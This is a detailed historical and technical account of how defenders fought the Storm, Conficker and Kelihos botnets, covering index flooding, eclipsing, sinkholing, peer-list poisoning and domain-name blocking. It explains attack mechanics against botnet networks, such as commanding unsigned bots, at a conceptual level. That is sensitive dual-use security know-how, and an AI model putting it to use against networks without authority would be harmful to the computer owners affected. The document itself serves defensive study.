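Holz and colleagues also tested two ways to keep bots from finding their servers. Both interfered with the bots' search but left the malware on the infected computers.

In the first attack, called eclipsing, the researchers surrounded one of Storm's keys with false peers whose IDs were closer to it than those of any real peer. They then announced these peers to the rest of the network. A bot searching for the key should have ended up at a false peer, which could withhold the operators' entry. The method had worked in Kad, a related file-sharing network, but it failed in Overnet because Overnet's software stored each entry on twenty peers, which were not necessarily those closest to the key. Copies were scattered over the whole range of IDs, so a bot could still find one outside the area the false peers controlled.

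The second attack, pollution, flooded a key with worthless entries. The researchers' program crawled the network and tried to publish false entries on peers whose IDs shared at least the first four binary digits with the key, a group that covers one-sixteenth of the possible IDs. Each round took about five seconds. The program tried to reach about 2,200 peers, and about 400 accepted the entries. It had to keep repeating this because Storm's machines kept publishing entries too.

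To see whether the flood worked, the researchers searched for the same key from a second computer on another network. Within minutes the genuine entries had almost disappeared from the results, and they came back after the attack stopped. The flood had not erased them, and a program that asked every peer could still find them. But an ordinary search began near the key, collected many false entries there and stopped before it reached the copies farther away. The scattered copies that had defeated the first attack therefore did not help a bot whose search stopped early.

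The test shows that flooding can block one key for as long as the defender keeps it up. Holz and colleagues concluded that they could disrupt the botnet's communication by flooding all of Storm's keys. That would have been a much larger job, because the keys changed every day and they saw Storm entries under roughly 1,000 different keys a day in Overnet. Each version of the malware used only 32 keys, so many versions must have been in circulation.

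In their evaluation of takedown methods, Rossow and colleagues (2013) wrongly say that Holz and colleagues effectively kept Storm's bots from reaching their servers by injecting peers with IDs close to Storm's keys. The original study reports that this attack failed, and Dark Reading also reported the failure in 2008. The attacks' names may have caused the confusion, because Enright and colleagues use "Eclipse attack" for the flooding method. Elsewhere in their paper, Rossow and colleagues correctly describe the successful method as overwriting the entries under the keys.

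Davis, Fernandez and colleagues (2008), in *Sybil attacks as a mitigation strategy against the Storm botnet*, simulated how many false peers a defender would need to disrupt the bots' communication as the botnet grew. They point out that false peers have to stay active and follow the network's rules, or the bots will drop them from their lists. A defender who uses flooding has to keep publishing but does not need a place in those lists.

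Enright and colleagues saw both kinds of attack on the live network, often several at once. Storm was still operating despite the attacks when they described it in 2008. The researchers were also getting in one another's way. Enright's crawler had to detect and filter out false peers that others had planted, and several times somebody flooded it with so much traffic that it could hardly work. The attackers may have been rival spammers or other researchers, but Enright's group could not tell.

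### Outsiders show that they can command the bots

Flooding a key could only keep bots away from the operators, but a defender who took the operators' place could tell the bots what to do. On 29 December 2008, Georg Wicherski, Tillmann Werner, Felix Leder and Mark Schlösser gave a talk with a live demonstration at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. In the talk, *Stormfucker* (2008), they promised to show how to "own" Storm. Werner later took part in the attack on Kelihos.

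According to Virus Bulletin's *Researchers crack into Storm botnet* (2009), the researchers had worked out how bots and control servers communicated and written software that could join the network, pose as a control server and send the bots any command. Rossow and colleagues explain that Storm did not sign its commands, so anyone could make the bots download and run a program. The control servers identified themselves with a cryptographic key, but Joe Stewart of SecureWorks had presented that key at a conference and warned that whoever reverse-engineered it could take over any number of bots.

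The researchers also wrote software to remove Storm from infected computers and tested it on sealed laboratory networks, but they never released it on the internet. The University of Bonn's *Malware Analysis* page, which describes the work of Leder and Werner, gives only legal reasons: cleaning other people's computers without permission would have met the criteria for computer sabotage. Laboratory tests cannot show how well the software would have worked on tens of thousands of different computers. But the method was sound in principle, and twelve years later police with legal authority used a similar one on Emotet's bots.

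Storm's operators had built a network that was hard to disconnect, but they had not ensured that only they could command it. Emotet's central command had left it exposed to anyone who captured its servers. Storm was exposed even to outsiders who had not captured a server, because the shared index would direct bots to any machine that published under the right keys.

### How Storm ended

By the time of the demonstration, Storm's operators had been silent for more than three months. Stewart reported in a January 2009 review for SecureWorks that the botnet "finally died" on 18 September 2008. Dark Reading's *Storm May Finally Be Over* (2008) reported in October that the security company Damballa still counted about 47,000 infected computers, and that some of them were checking in with one another although no orders were coming.

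Storm had shrunk greatly before that. Damballa put the botnet's peak at close to half a million infected computers in January 2008, ten times the October figure. Enright had seen most of the decline in 2007, before the peak Damballa reported, but both linked the decline to Microsoft's malware removal tool, which began to detect Storm in the second half of 2007. Stewart wrote that the tool removed hundreds of thousands of bots at a time.

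Researchers had also disrupted Storm, but Stewart thought its peer-to-peer design had kept anyone from taking over the whole botnet at once. The design did not protect it from the removal tool, which ran on the infected computers and did not need to find the operators, their relays or the day's keys. To keep the botnet at its old size, the operators would have had to infect new computers as fast as Microsoft cleaned the old ones.

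Nobody outside the group could say why the operators gave up. Stewart thought someone who had infiltrated Storm might be interfering with it. Paul Royal of Damballa thought the success of very large botnets had hurt them by drawing so much attention from researchers and the press. The operators also lost bots each week that Storm stayed silent, which made a return less worthwhile. Spam volumes hardly changed when Storm stopped, because by then it was sending little of the total.

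Stewart regarded Waledac as a rewrite of Storm, but malware much closer to the original appeared in April 2010. *A Breeze of Storm* (Leder, 2010) found that it used the same name for its configuration file as Storm. However, its developers had removed the peer list and replaced the peer-to-peer channel with one based on HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to contact servers.

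## Conficker: generated domain names and a peer-to-peer update channel, from 2008

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and joined several million of them into a botnet. Its bots tried to reach their operators through domain names they computed themselves, as Srizbi's bots did after the McColo shutdown. Unlike Storm's operators, Conficker's operators signed the programs they sent, so defenders who controlled the domain names could not command the bots. Defenders could only keep the operators from reaching the bots, which required controlling all of the generated names each day.

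### A worm that arrived after the patch

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw that let an attacker run a program on a Windows computer over the network without a password. Conficker started using the flaw four weeks later. SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, tracked the outbreak by monitoring a block of internet addresses. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed them. By nine the next morning the number was 115,000 an hour, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security. The security firm Qualys estimated in January 2009 that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

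A second version, B, followed on 29 December. It also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, so it reached computers that the first version, A, could not have. Britain's Ministry of Defence found it on its machines in early January, and the French and German militaries had outbreaks too.

Estimates of the botnet's size differed as widely as they had for Storm. The security company F-Secure put the peak at 15 million computers. In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) reported that by March they had seen version A at 4.7 million internet addresses and version B at 6.7 million. Because some computers had appeared at several addresses, they estimated that fewer than 1 million computers with A and 3 million with B were active, and they thought the press figures were probably too high.

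### Two hundred and fifty names a day

Bots running version A got the date from a well-known website and fed it into a domain generation algorithm, which produced the same 250 names for every bot. Each name consisted of random letters and one of five endings, such as .com or .info. The bots tried the names, and if a server at one of them sent back a program, they checked its signature before running it. Version B worked the same way but used different starting values, so its list never overlapped with A's.

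To sign a program, the operators first computed its hash, a short number that changes if anybody alters the program. They encrypted the program using the hash as the password, then signed the hash with their secret key. A bot used the public key it carried to recover the hash, decrypted the program and computed the hash again. If the two hashes differed, it discarded the program. Several groups worked out the algorithm that generated the domain names and registered some of them, but because of the signature check they could only count the bots that contacted them.

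SRI's researchers analyzed each version as it appeared. The table gives their figures, except for the number of names that a version C bot tried, which comes from Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009). (Downadup is another name for Conficker, and Microsoft calls version C "D".)

| Version | First seen | Names computed each day | Names each bot tried | Endings | How often |
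|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 250 | 5 | every 3 hours |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 250 | 8 | every 2 hours |
| C | March 2009 | 50,000 | 500 | 110 | once a day, from 1 April |

### From one customer's bill to a working group

At first one small company, Support Intelligence, did much of the blocking. It was buying 500 names a day through an ordinary registrar, at its own expense, and pointing them to sinkholes. On 28 January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own account, says that other companies had begun to contribute money by then, but that the arrangement was still "fundamentally unsustainable". Two months earlier, FireEye had lost Srizbi's names because it could not keep paying for them, and The Rendon Group reports that the people fighting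 Conficker had that failure in mind.

Instead of buying the names, the group could ask registries to withhold them from sale. Three companies, VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar, ran the registries for all five of version A's endings. Their representatives met ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several researchers in Atlanta on 3 February and agreed to block the names. ICANN waived the fees that the registries would normally have owed it. Version B had added three endings, including China's .cn. The group expected trouble over .cn, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly. According to some analysts, they also took over names that were already registered, without checking who owned them.

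Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February and offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Conficker's authors. By then the coalition had secured every domain name Conficker would generate over the next ten days. It became known as the Conficker Working Group and eventually listed 30 member organisations, including antivirus companies, network companies, registries, Facebook, SRI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Georgia Tech stored the sinkhole records because the companies, many of them competitors, regarded it as neutral.

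Nobody in the group could give orders. About a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus. Most members had other jobs and worked on Conficker at night and on weekends. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 subscribers. Some members feared that the worm's author was one of them, and the group split the list into smaller ones for tasks such as analyzing the malware and registering domain names.

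### The operators answer

The operators reacted within days of the announcement. On 16 February researchers found a variant of B that could receive an update without contacting any domain name. On the evening of 4 March, California time, bots running version B began upgrading to a new version. A member of the Working Group noticed when a honeypot that already had version B received a different file. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran's *Conficker C Analysis* (2009) traces the upgrades to the generated names, so the operators had gained control of at least one.

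On 10 and 17 March the group failed to secure a name on version B's list, mainly because of human error in preparing the lists, and more bots upgraded. The Rendon Group's review is inconsistent about whether two or three names were missed in March, but it puts the number of upgraded computers at nearly a million. SRI found no sign that any computer with version A had upgraded.

The size of that loss follows from how version B worked. Each bot tried all 250 of the day's names, so an operator with one free name could reach every bot that was switched on that day. From 12 February to 17 March, version B's bots computed 8,500 names. Even if three slipped through, the defenders had held more than 99.9% of them, but that did not stop bots from reaching any that were free.

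Version C did not spread to new computers, and Symantec's *The Downadup Codex* calls it "more of an update than a new worm". From 1 April its bots would compute 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, nearly all of them assigned to individual countries. If the defenders had kept missing about one name in 2,800, as they had in the previous weeks, they would have missed about 18 names a day.

But each bot would try only 500 of the 50,000 names, chosen at random, so registering one free name would have reached about 1% of the bots that day. Registering all 18 would have reached roughly a sixth of them, and reaching half in a day would have taken about 69 names. Symantec suggested that the limit kept the bots from overloading the operators' own server, since few servers could cope with millions of bots calling every two or three hours.

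An operator could have partly made up for this by registering a new name every day. Symantec calculated that this would reach a third of the bots within a month, a figure that comes from adding up the daily 1%. If each bot draws a fresh sample every day, some bots get the update twice and the share after 30 days is closer to a quarter. The operator would have needed only 30 names for this, while the defenders would have had to secure 1.5 million over the same month.

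### A hundred registries in three weeks

The Working Group had less than three weeks to bring in the national registries before 1 April. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) says the task looked impossible at first. ICANN had never tried to organise an emergency response with all the national registries, and some of its contact details were wrong or led to people without the authority to act. ICANN sent each registry a list of the names under its ending and a briefing on why they mattered. Companies such as Afilias also ran the technical side for a dozen or so countries, which reduced some of the work of covering all 110 endings.

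The vast majority of registries cooperated. A few said that blocking the names would break their national rules, and some wanted a court order first, which was difficult because the list changed daily. One accused ICANN of threatening it. The registries also had to check each name against those already in use, because the randomly generated names sometimes matched real ones. Version B's list for 13 March included a domain that belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of bots would have contacted it. The airline pointed the domain to one of the group's sinkholes in time.

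Newspapers and television had warned of a possible disaster on 1 April, although the Working Group had told reporters that it expected nothing special. Nothing happened. The Rendon Group's review says that the defenders had blocked all the names, which is hard to reconcile with its own report that some registries declined. Michael Holstein of Cleveland State University looked up the day's 50,000 names and found that 32,947 led nowhere. Of the rest, 8,500 pointed into a single network and 2,737 into another, which fits a few large sinkholes. His check shows that strangers had not bought up the names in large numbers, but it cannot settle how complete the blocking was, because a name that leads nowhere may be blocked by a registry or still available to buy.

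Piscitello concluded that blocking names in advance "does not scale". The operators could multiply the names and endings by changing a few lines of their software, while for each new ending the defenders had to find another organisation, persuade it to help and keep it cooperating. Some national registries later told the group that they would stop blocking version C's names, partly because of the staff time it took.

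### The update that needed no names

Several members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 names were a distraction. Version C also had a peer-to-peer channel, and Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran's *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009) found that the operators apparently meant this channel to replace the names. A version C bot computed names only if the peer-to-peer channel had failed to start or had no program to share.

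The peer-to-peer channel only distributed programs from the operators. Version C bots found peers by probing addresses across the internet, whereas Storm bots had started from a list that came with the malware. When two bots connected, they compared the version numbers of the latest program each had received. The bot with the higher number sent its program to the other, which checked the program's signature before running it. If the numbers were equal, the bots disconnected.

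If the bots repeat this often enough, they all end up with the same program, although no bot has a count of the others or a record of which ones have the program. The operators therefore only had to give a new program to a few bots, and the 1% that a single domain name could reach was enough. If each bot with the program passes it to one new bot in every round, the share doubles from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and so on, and every bot has it by the seventh round. Real bots would take longer, because they would increasingly contact others that already had the program and would often get no reply.

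The peer-to-peer channel had no domain names for defenders to buy or block. They could have joined the network as peers, but they could not have passed off their own program as the latest version, because the signature also covered the version number. SRI's researchers wrote in September 2009 that defenders had no means of hindering this channel comparable to their control of the domain names. But the channel gave the operators less detailed control over the bots, because it carried no reports back and gave them no way to make the bots act together unless they wrote such functions into the program they sent.

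Conficker's operators used the peer-to-peer channel on about 7 April 2009, while defenders were still guarding the generated domain names. Bots running version C passed one another a program that researchers labelled version E. It installed the malware for Waledac, a spam botnet that Microsoft took to court in 2010, and a fake antivirus product called SpyProtect 2009, which warned of invented infections and asked for money to remove them. On 3 May version E deleted itself and left version C in place. The fixed end date suggests that the operators had rented out the botnet, and most researchers interpreted it that way.

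The product sold for $50 to $100. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it, and that in 2011 the FBI and police in other countries arrested several people linked to the $72 million business behind it. The sales cannot all have come from Conficker, because version C was visible at just over a million addresses in April 2009 and nearly every owner would have had to pay. The figure more likely covers everything the business sold, through any channel.

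### Why the operators did so little

Version E was the operators' last observed action with Conficker. Researchers had warned of attacks on whole countries or on the internet itself, and some thought a month of spam and fake antivirus software was too petty for such well-made malware. The Rendon Group collected their theories. The operators might have been waiting for a buyer, testing the defenders, or diverting attention from other botnets. A government might also have been behind Conficker. There is little or no evidence for any of these theories.

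The simplest reading is that the operators had planned to sell fake antivirus software from the start. On its first day, version A tried to download a fake antivirus program from a fixed website before it computed any domain names. This reading doesn't explain why the operators stopped pursuing a profitable business.

Blocking the names is only part of the answer. It cut the operators off from all the version A bots and most of the version B bots, and these two versions made up most of the botnet. But nobody had closed the peer-to-peer channel, so the operators could have sent the version C bots a new program on any day. They let those bots dwindle instead. Version C could not infect new computers, so by December 2009 researchers saw it at only 300,000 to 400,000 addresses.

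The remaining factor is the attention Conficker attracted. Before it had done much harm, it had brought together Microsoft, the FBI, more than a hundred registries and most of the antivirus industry, and there was a reward for catching its authors. One researcher told The Rendon Group that other malware of the time was causing far more damage. Any use of the botnet gave investigators evidence to follow, and the fake antivirus sales left a trail of payments. Asghari and colleagues write that the April update led police to step up the search for the authors. Several members of the Working Group believed that the publicity had scared the operators off. Paul Royal of Damballa had similarly thought that very large botnets like Storm suffered from their own success.

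This is plausible but unproven, since the operators never explained themselves. If it is right, the botnet's size was less useful to them than it appeared. A botnet of several million computers can send more spam than one of 100,000, but it also gives competitors, companies and governments a reason to work together against it. The operators of a smaller botnet would probably never have had to deal with national domain registries around the world.

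Defenders also have limited attention. Members of the Working Group disagreed about whether the security community could have handled two threats of this size at once. One said it would have found a way, and another said there was "no chance". A third thought this situation had already happened, and that Zeus, a family of malware that steals bank details, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

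### What the Working Group thought it had achieved

The Rendon Group based its review on interviews with 15 members of the Working Group, who also commented on the draft. Nearly all of them thought the group had achieved its main aim, which was to keep Conficker's author from using the botnet for a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and they could not know what attack, if any, they had prevented. Some said that a determined author would have found a gap in the blocking, and that this one did not seem to have tried very hard.

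They were harsher about the effort to clean infected computers, using phrases such as "absolute failure". The group had not made cleaning a central aim at first, because some members expected to hold the domain names only until owners installed the patch and updated their antivirus software, but many owners never did. Conficker switched off Windows updates and common antivirus products and blocked access to security companies' websites, so the usual automatic cleaning often did not reach an infected computer. People who cleaned a machine by hand could reinfect it with their own USB stick. A year after the outbreak, computers infected with versions A and B were still contacting the sinkholes from about 6 million IP addresses.

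Members of the Conficker Working Group most often said they would have prepared for a longer effort. Versions A and B generated new domain names every day with no end date, so as long as bots running them existed, somebody had to keep the operators from getting 500 names a day. When asked what would have helped, members mostly wanted a paid staff of no more than four or five people.

### Six years of sinkhole records

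Conficker offered an unusually good way to measure how fast people remove malware, because its operators had abandoned it while the bots kept contacting the sinkholes. In an active botnet, the number of bots can fall because owners are cleaning their machines or because the operators are infecting fewer new ones. Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to study cleanup alone.

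The researchers first had to estimate the number of infected computers from their addresses. The logs contained 223 million different addresses for 2009, but a computer's address could change, which inflated the total just as it had distorted counts of Storm. They therefore counted the addresses seen in each hour, which left a computer little time to appear under more than one. For each of 62 countries, they fitted a curve describing how fast infections grew, how high they peaked and how fast they then fell. Finally, they looked for characteristics of the countries that correlated with how fast infections fell.

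Nearly a million computers still had Conficker at the end of the period Asghari and colleagues studied. In the median country, the number of bots fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a botnet takes about a year and a half to halve and five years to shrink to a tenth of its size. The number of bots apparently fell even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, so much of the decline may have come from people throwing out old machines.

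Six of the countries (Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) had national campaigns in which internet providers warned customers with infected computers and a website or call centre helped them. The researchers expected infections to fall faster there but found no visible effect, which they called "somewhat surprising, and disappointing" in a passage quoted by The Register. General conditions, such as how developed a country's computer networks were and how common unlicensed software was, explained much of the difference between countries. People with pirated copies of Windows are less likely to install its updates.

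The finding may understate how effective the campaigns were. The German centre opened in 2010, and its staff told the researchers that most of the German response to Conficker had come before that. Providers may also have decided that a botnet without an operator was not worth calling customers about, in which case a campaign that failed against Conficker could still work against a botnet that was stealing from bank accounts. Finland, which the researchers did not list among the six, had run a similar scheme since 2005 and had consistently low infection rates, though a comparison of countries cannot show that the scheme was the cause.

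The infections continued after the study. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports that more than 700,000 addresses were still routinely contacting the sinkholes almost seven years after the outbreak. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security group that had been in the Working Group from the start, continued the monitoring. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents, advises network managers to treat a Conficker infection as a sign that very old, unprotected systems are still running.

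Conficker's operators had lost or given up their bots, but other attackers could still use the infected computers. Asghari's team compared its data with records from GameOver Zeus, a later botnet that also generated domain names, and found that up to 10% of the computers with that malware also had Conficker, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*.

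## The 2012 study that measured and attacked live peer-to-peer botnets

Defenders never found a way to block Conficker's peer-to-peer channel, but its operators hardly used it. Rossow and colleagues studied botnets whose operators depended on such channels every day, and excluded Conficker because its channel was only a backup. In November 2012 they counted the bots in all eleven peer-to-peer botnets then active, and they tested attacks on these botnets while criminals were still running them. Some of the researchers, including Tillmann Werner, had attacked botnets before.

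The eleven botnets belonged to four families of malware. Sality and ZeroAccess installed other malware on infected computers, Zeus stole bank details, and Kelihos mainly sent spam. Seven of the eleven were ZeroAccess botnets, because each version of that malware ran on several networks that did not exchange messages.

### A botnet as a graph

The study models a botnet as a directed graph, G = (V, E), where V is the set of bots and E is the set of links between them. A link (u, v) means that bot u has bot v in its peer list. The links are directed because v may not have u in its own list. The model divides V into routable peers, non-routable peers and unreachable ones, such as computers that are switched off but still appear in other bots' lists.

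Each entry in a bot's peer list is a link from that bot to another. A bot's in-degree, the number of links pointing to it, measures its popularity. A popular bot has more influence on how orders spread because more bots contact it.

Suppose a botnet has five bots, each with two entries in its peer list. Bots A to D are routable, and bot E is behind a firewall.

| Bot | Peer list | In-degree |
|---|---|---|
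| A | B, C | 3 |
| B | C, D | 2 |
| C | A, D | 3 |
| D | A, B | 2 |
| E (non-routable) | A, C | 0 |

Bot E can fetch orders from A or C, so it works as well as any other bot, but no other bot has E in its peer list.

Rossow and colleagues build all their attacks on two weaknesses they call intrinsic to peer-to-peer botnets. Bots have to cooperate, because a bot that contacts no other bots receives no orders. They also cannot authenticate one another, so a bot may be cooperating with a defender. The need to cooperate follows from the design, but the lack of authentication is more a matter of degree, since Sality's bots at least rated their peers by how they behaved.

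### What crawlers miss and sensors find

A crawler, like the one that counted Storm's bots, follows the links from bot to bot. If it starts at A, it finds B and C in A's list, then D in B's list. It never finds E, because no bot it can query has E in its list.

A sensor is a machine that behaves like a bot and waits for other bots to contact it. The defender gets A to add the sensor to its peer list. When E next asks A for contacts, A may send it the sensor's address, and E may later contact the sensor. This works well only if the sensor is in many peer lists, so Rossow and colleagues introduced theirs three weeks before the count and checked that the daily number of machines making contact had levelled off.

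The researchers ran crawlers in all eleven botnets for 24 hours on a weekday. They used sensors in only seven, because the way the other four sent messages made a fair comparison harder. The table shows the results for those seven. It adds together the counts for the four networks of ZeroAccess's second version, so an address that appeared in two of them is counted twice.

| Botnet | Addresses the crawler found | Addresses that answered the crawler | Addresses that contacted the sensor |
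|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 | 1,154,329 | 278,531 | 1,403,749 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 |

For the third version of Sality, the sensor recorded 111 times as many addresses as had answered the crawler, and for Zeus, 23 times as many. Most of the bots were in the same position as E. A Sality bot kept only routable peers in its list and sent just one of them each time another bot asked, so the crawler got little from each reply and could not discover the bots that weren't routable.

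ZeroAccess bots stored every address they received, including those of non-routable peers. The crawler therefore found almost as many addresses as the sensor did, but could not contact most of them to check whether they belonged to bots. Many probably did not, as only 54% of the addresses the crawler found in one of the four networks ever contacted the sensor.

The sensor could make this check on bots behind firewalls. When such a bot contacts an outside machine, the firewall lets the reply through, so the sensor could send a question back. Of the ZeroAccess bots that contacted the sensor, 98% answered as a bot should.

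Sensors miss some bots too. In each botnet, between 87% and 98.5% of the addresses that answered the crawler also turned up at the sensor, so the researchers recommend using both methods. *Review of Advanced Monitoring Mechanisms in Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Botnets* (2022) describes the same trade-off: firewalls stop crawlers, while a sensor's coverage depends on its popularity. It adds that some operators have learned to detect both crawlers and sensors.

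A year after the count, Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, checked a crawl of the botnet against separate evidence. One of ZeroAccess's programs looked up certain domain names for no apparent purpose. The researchers registered the names that were still unregistered and recorded lookups from 336,609 blocks of neighbouring internet addresses. The crawl had found bots in only 200,708 of those blocks, or about 60%.

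### Why an address is not a machine

All the figures in the table are counts of internet addresses. Counting addresses had already inflated estimates of the size of Storm and Conficker. It can also undercount, because several infected computers in one office may share an address.

The researchers could measure the difference for Zeus because each bot had an ID computed from the computer's name and its hard drive. The ID stayed the same even if the owner removed the malware and the computer was later infected again. The sensor's 193,495 addresses belonged to about 140,000 IDs. On average, 19% of the IDs appeared at more than one address within 24 hours. About three-fifths of these stayed within one large range of addresses, probably because the customer's internet provider had assigned a new address. The others moved between ranges and may have been laptops.

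Rossow and colleagues' data on Zeus suggest that their totals, which they call reasonable lower bounds on the size of the botnets, can be too high. The sensor missed 13% of the Zeus addresses that had answered the crawler. If it missed the same share of all Zeus bots, the botnet had about 161,000 bots that day, well below the number of addresses. Sality's bots did not normally exchange IDs, so nobody can correct its count of 912,090 addresses in this way. The comparison between crawler and sensor is more reliable than the totals, because bots changing addresses cannot explain a gap of 111 to 1.

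### Three steps to a sinkhole

The study divides a sinkholing attack into three steps. The defender announces the sinkhole to as many bots as possible, then isolates the bots by removing every other working entry from their peer lists, and then makes sure they do not turn to a fallback channel.

In the botnet of five, the defender can contact A, B, C and D directly and replace all eight of their entries with the address of a sinkhole, S. The defender cannot contact E, which still has A and C in its list. But when E next requests contacts from A, A sends it the address of S. E then contacts S, which replies with a list that displaces A and C. In the model's terms, the defender has deleted ten links and inserted at least five new ones. Every live bot now lists a sinkhole and no other routable peer, which is how the researchers define success.

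The operator can still give A a signed order, but the order stays there because no other bot contacts A any more. If the defender had overlooked D, D would still have A in its list and could fetch the order. The sinkhole also has to keep answering, because if S stopped, the bots would drop it from their lists, and any with a fallback channel would try that channel.

Kelihos was easy to attack in this way. Its bots gave priority to the most recently active peers and accepted unrequested peer lists, so a defender could replace a bot's whole list at once. The defender had to do this to only a few routable bots, because the false entries then spread through the network. Each bot also carried a fallback domain name that led to another infected computer, but it used the name only if none of its peers responded, so a working sinkhole kept the fallback from starting.

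ZeroAccess took more effort to sinkhole because its bots constantly announced live peers to one another, and a new entry in a routable bot's list usually disappeared within seconds. A defender had to keep flooding the network with announcements of the sinkhole. These could not reach non-routable bots directly, but other bots' announcements couldn't either, so a sinkhole entry that got into a non-routable bot's list was likely to stay there. The researchers' test program overwrote the whole peer list of bots running either version.

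ZeroAccess had no fallback channel, but it existed to install other programs, and one of those could have reconnected the bots. The researchers examined the programs it was distributing in November 2012 and found none that did this. They expected a full attack to succeed over time but did not carry one out.

### Splitting the network instead

A defender can also split a botnet into parts that cannot exchange orders. In the botnet of five, deleting four links (A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A) separates A, C and E from B and D. This takes fewer deletions than the ten needed for the sinkhole, but bots within each part can still pass orders to each other, and an operator who contacts one routable bot in each part can command all five. To stop orders completely, the defender would have to isolate every bot.

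Splitting has an advantage over sinkholing because it leaves the operator nothing to attack. A sinkhole is easy to recognise because far more bots connect to it than to any real bot. But Rossow and colleagues preferred sinkholing because it provides a record of victims, and they tested splitting only on single bots.

The researchers could isolate a bot in every botnet they tried, but whether it stayed isolated depended on whether other bots had it in their peer lists. If a defender empties E's list, E can't contact any other bot and none has E in its list, so E stays isolated unless it has a fallback. If the defender empties A's list, C, D and E still have A in theirs, so they contact A and it gets new peers from them. In the tests, routable bots recovered quickly in this way. Splitting the network would therefore probably fail unless the defender attacked all of it at once, and the study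 gives no evidence of whether that would work.

### Did every botnet fall to at least one attack?

Rossow and colleagues write that all the botnets were "susceptible to at least one of the mitigation strategies we model", but this doesn't mean that defenders could have taken down every one. The study supports that stronger claim for Kelihos, since defenders had already sinkholed two earlier versions. For ZeroAccess, the claim rests on successful tests and a forecast. The researchers call Zeus and Sality highly resilient to sinkholing, because Zeus had a fallback channel that would have undone such an attack and Sality's rating system protected much of its bots' peer lists.

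The claim holds for Zeus and Sality only in a weaker sense. The researchers could isolate single bots and place sinkhole addresses in many peer lists, but neither result shows that a defender could have cut the operators off from most of their bots for long.

The researchers thought defenders would also need other methods. They suggested capturing the equipment an operator uses to sign orders, much as police later used Emotet's own update system. They also suggested making a botnet unprofitable, for example by feeding false bank details to Zeus.

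### Waledac and Kelihos: one operator, several botnets

Among botnets without a shared index like Storm's, Waledac was the first that defenders disrupted through its peer lists. Its bots exchanged lists every 30 seconds and favoured recent entries, so false entries spread fast. Unlike Nugache two years earlier, Waledac did not sign its orders. According to Softpedia's *Microsoft Is on a Botnet Killing Spree, Takes Down Kelihos*, Waledac's successor Kelihos was sending spam in full force by January 2011, less than a year after the takedown, although it never became as large as Waledac.

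Kelihos had three layers. The top layer was a few machines called controllers, which the operators probably ran themselves. The middle layer was routers, which were infected computers with public addresses, and the bottom layer was workers, which were behind firewalls. On 26 September 2011, the Russian security company Kaspersky began redirecting the bots to its own machine while Microsoft used court orders to take the domain names. Within days, Kaspersky (2011) had counted 61,463 addresses, although it estimated that the botnet had 40,000 computers.

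This sinkhole held. Some months later, Microsoft reported that the operators had not regained control of the old botnet, which had shrunk to fewer than 10,000 computers. Microsoft's removal tool had cleaned nearly 28,000 computers. But somebody was already building a new botnet with a slightly altered version of the malware.

On 21 March 2012, the security companies Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and Dell SecureWorks and the volunteer researchers of the Honeynet Project attacked the second Kelihos botnet. They poisoned the peer lists and gave the bots a false list of the servers that handed out work. Kaspersky counted 109,000 infected systems at the sinkhole, so the operators had apparently built a larger botnet than the one they lost six months before. Werner told Dark Reading that the operators could have prevented the takeover only by producing an update within 10 to 15 minutes. The operators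 abandoned their command servers two days after the operation, according to the Honeynet Project's *Kelihos.B/Hlux.B botnet takedown* (2012).

A third version of Kelihos appeared almost at once. MajorGeeks' *Kelihos botnet taken down live on stage* repeats a remark by Werner that it had 40,000 bots 20 minutes after the second version was taken down. If the figure is right, the operators must have prepared the new botnet in advance. Rossow and colleagues found that the new version used practically the same peer-to-peer system and predicted that the same attack would work again. Threatpost's *Peer-to-Peer Botnets Resilient to Takedown Attempts* reports that Werner took down a version of Kelihos in front of an audience at the RSA Conference, a security industry event, in 2013.

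Kelihos was nevertheless still running in 2017. According to an FBI agent's affidavit (Peterson, 2017, *Application for a Search Warrant*), its operator paid 10 to 20 partners to infect computers, at a fixed rate per thousand, with a higher rate for American ones. He could therefore buy new bots to replace those he lost in a takedown.

Peterson named the operator as Peter Levashov, a Russian. Prosecutors had charged Levashov in 2009 with running Storm but dropped the case in 2014 because they could not arrest him. Spanish police arrested him on 7 April 2017, just as the FBI began to dismantle Kelihos. He later pleaded guilty, and HSToday, a news site on homeland security, reports that he had controlled Storm, Waledac and Kelihos. This confirmed the link researchers had seen in the software.

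The FBI's operation included all three steps of the study's scheme. The FBI sent the bots new peer lists that led to a sinkhole, and it had permission to send them a filter that would block contact with the infected routers, which made up about 10% of the botnet. It also had a court order to redirect three fallback domains. Kelihos's administrators called these "Golden Parachute Domains", because a bot that had lost all its peers could get a new list there. Peterson wrote that the operation would not be effective unless the FBI also controlled these domains.

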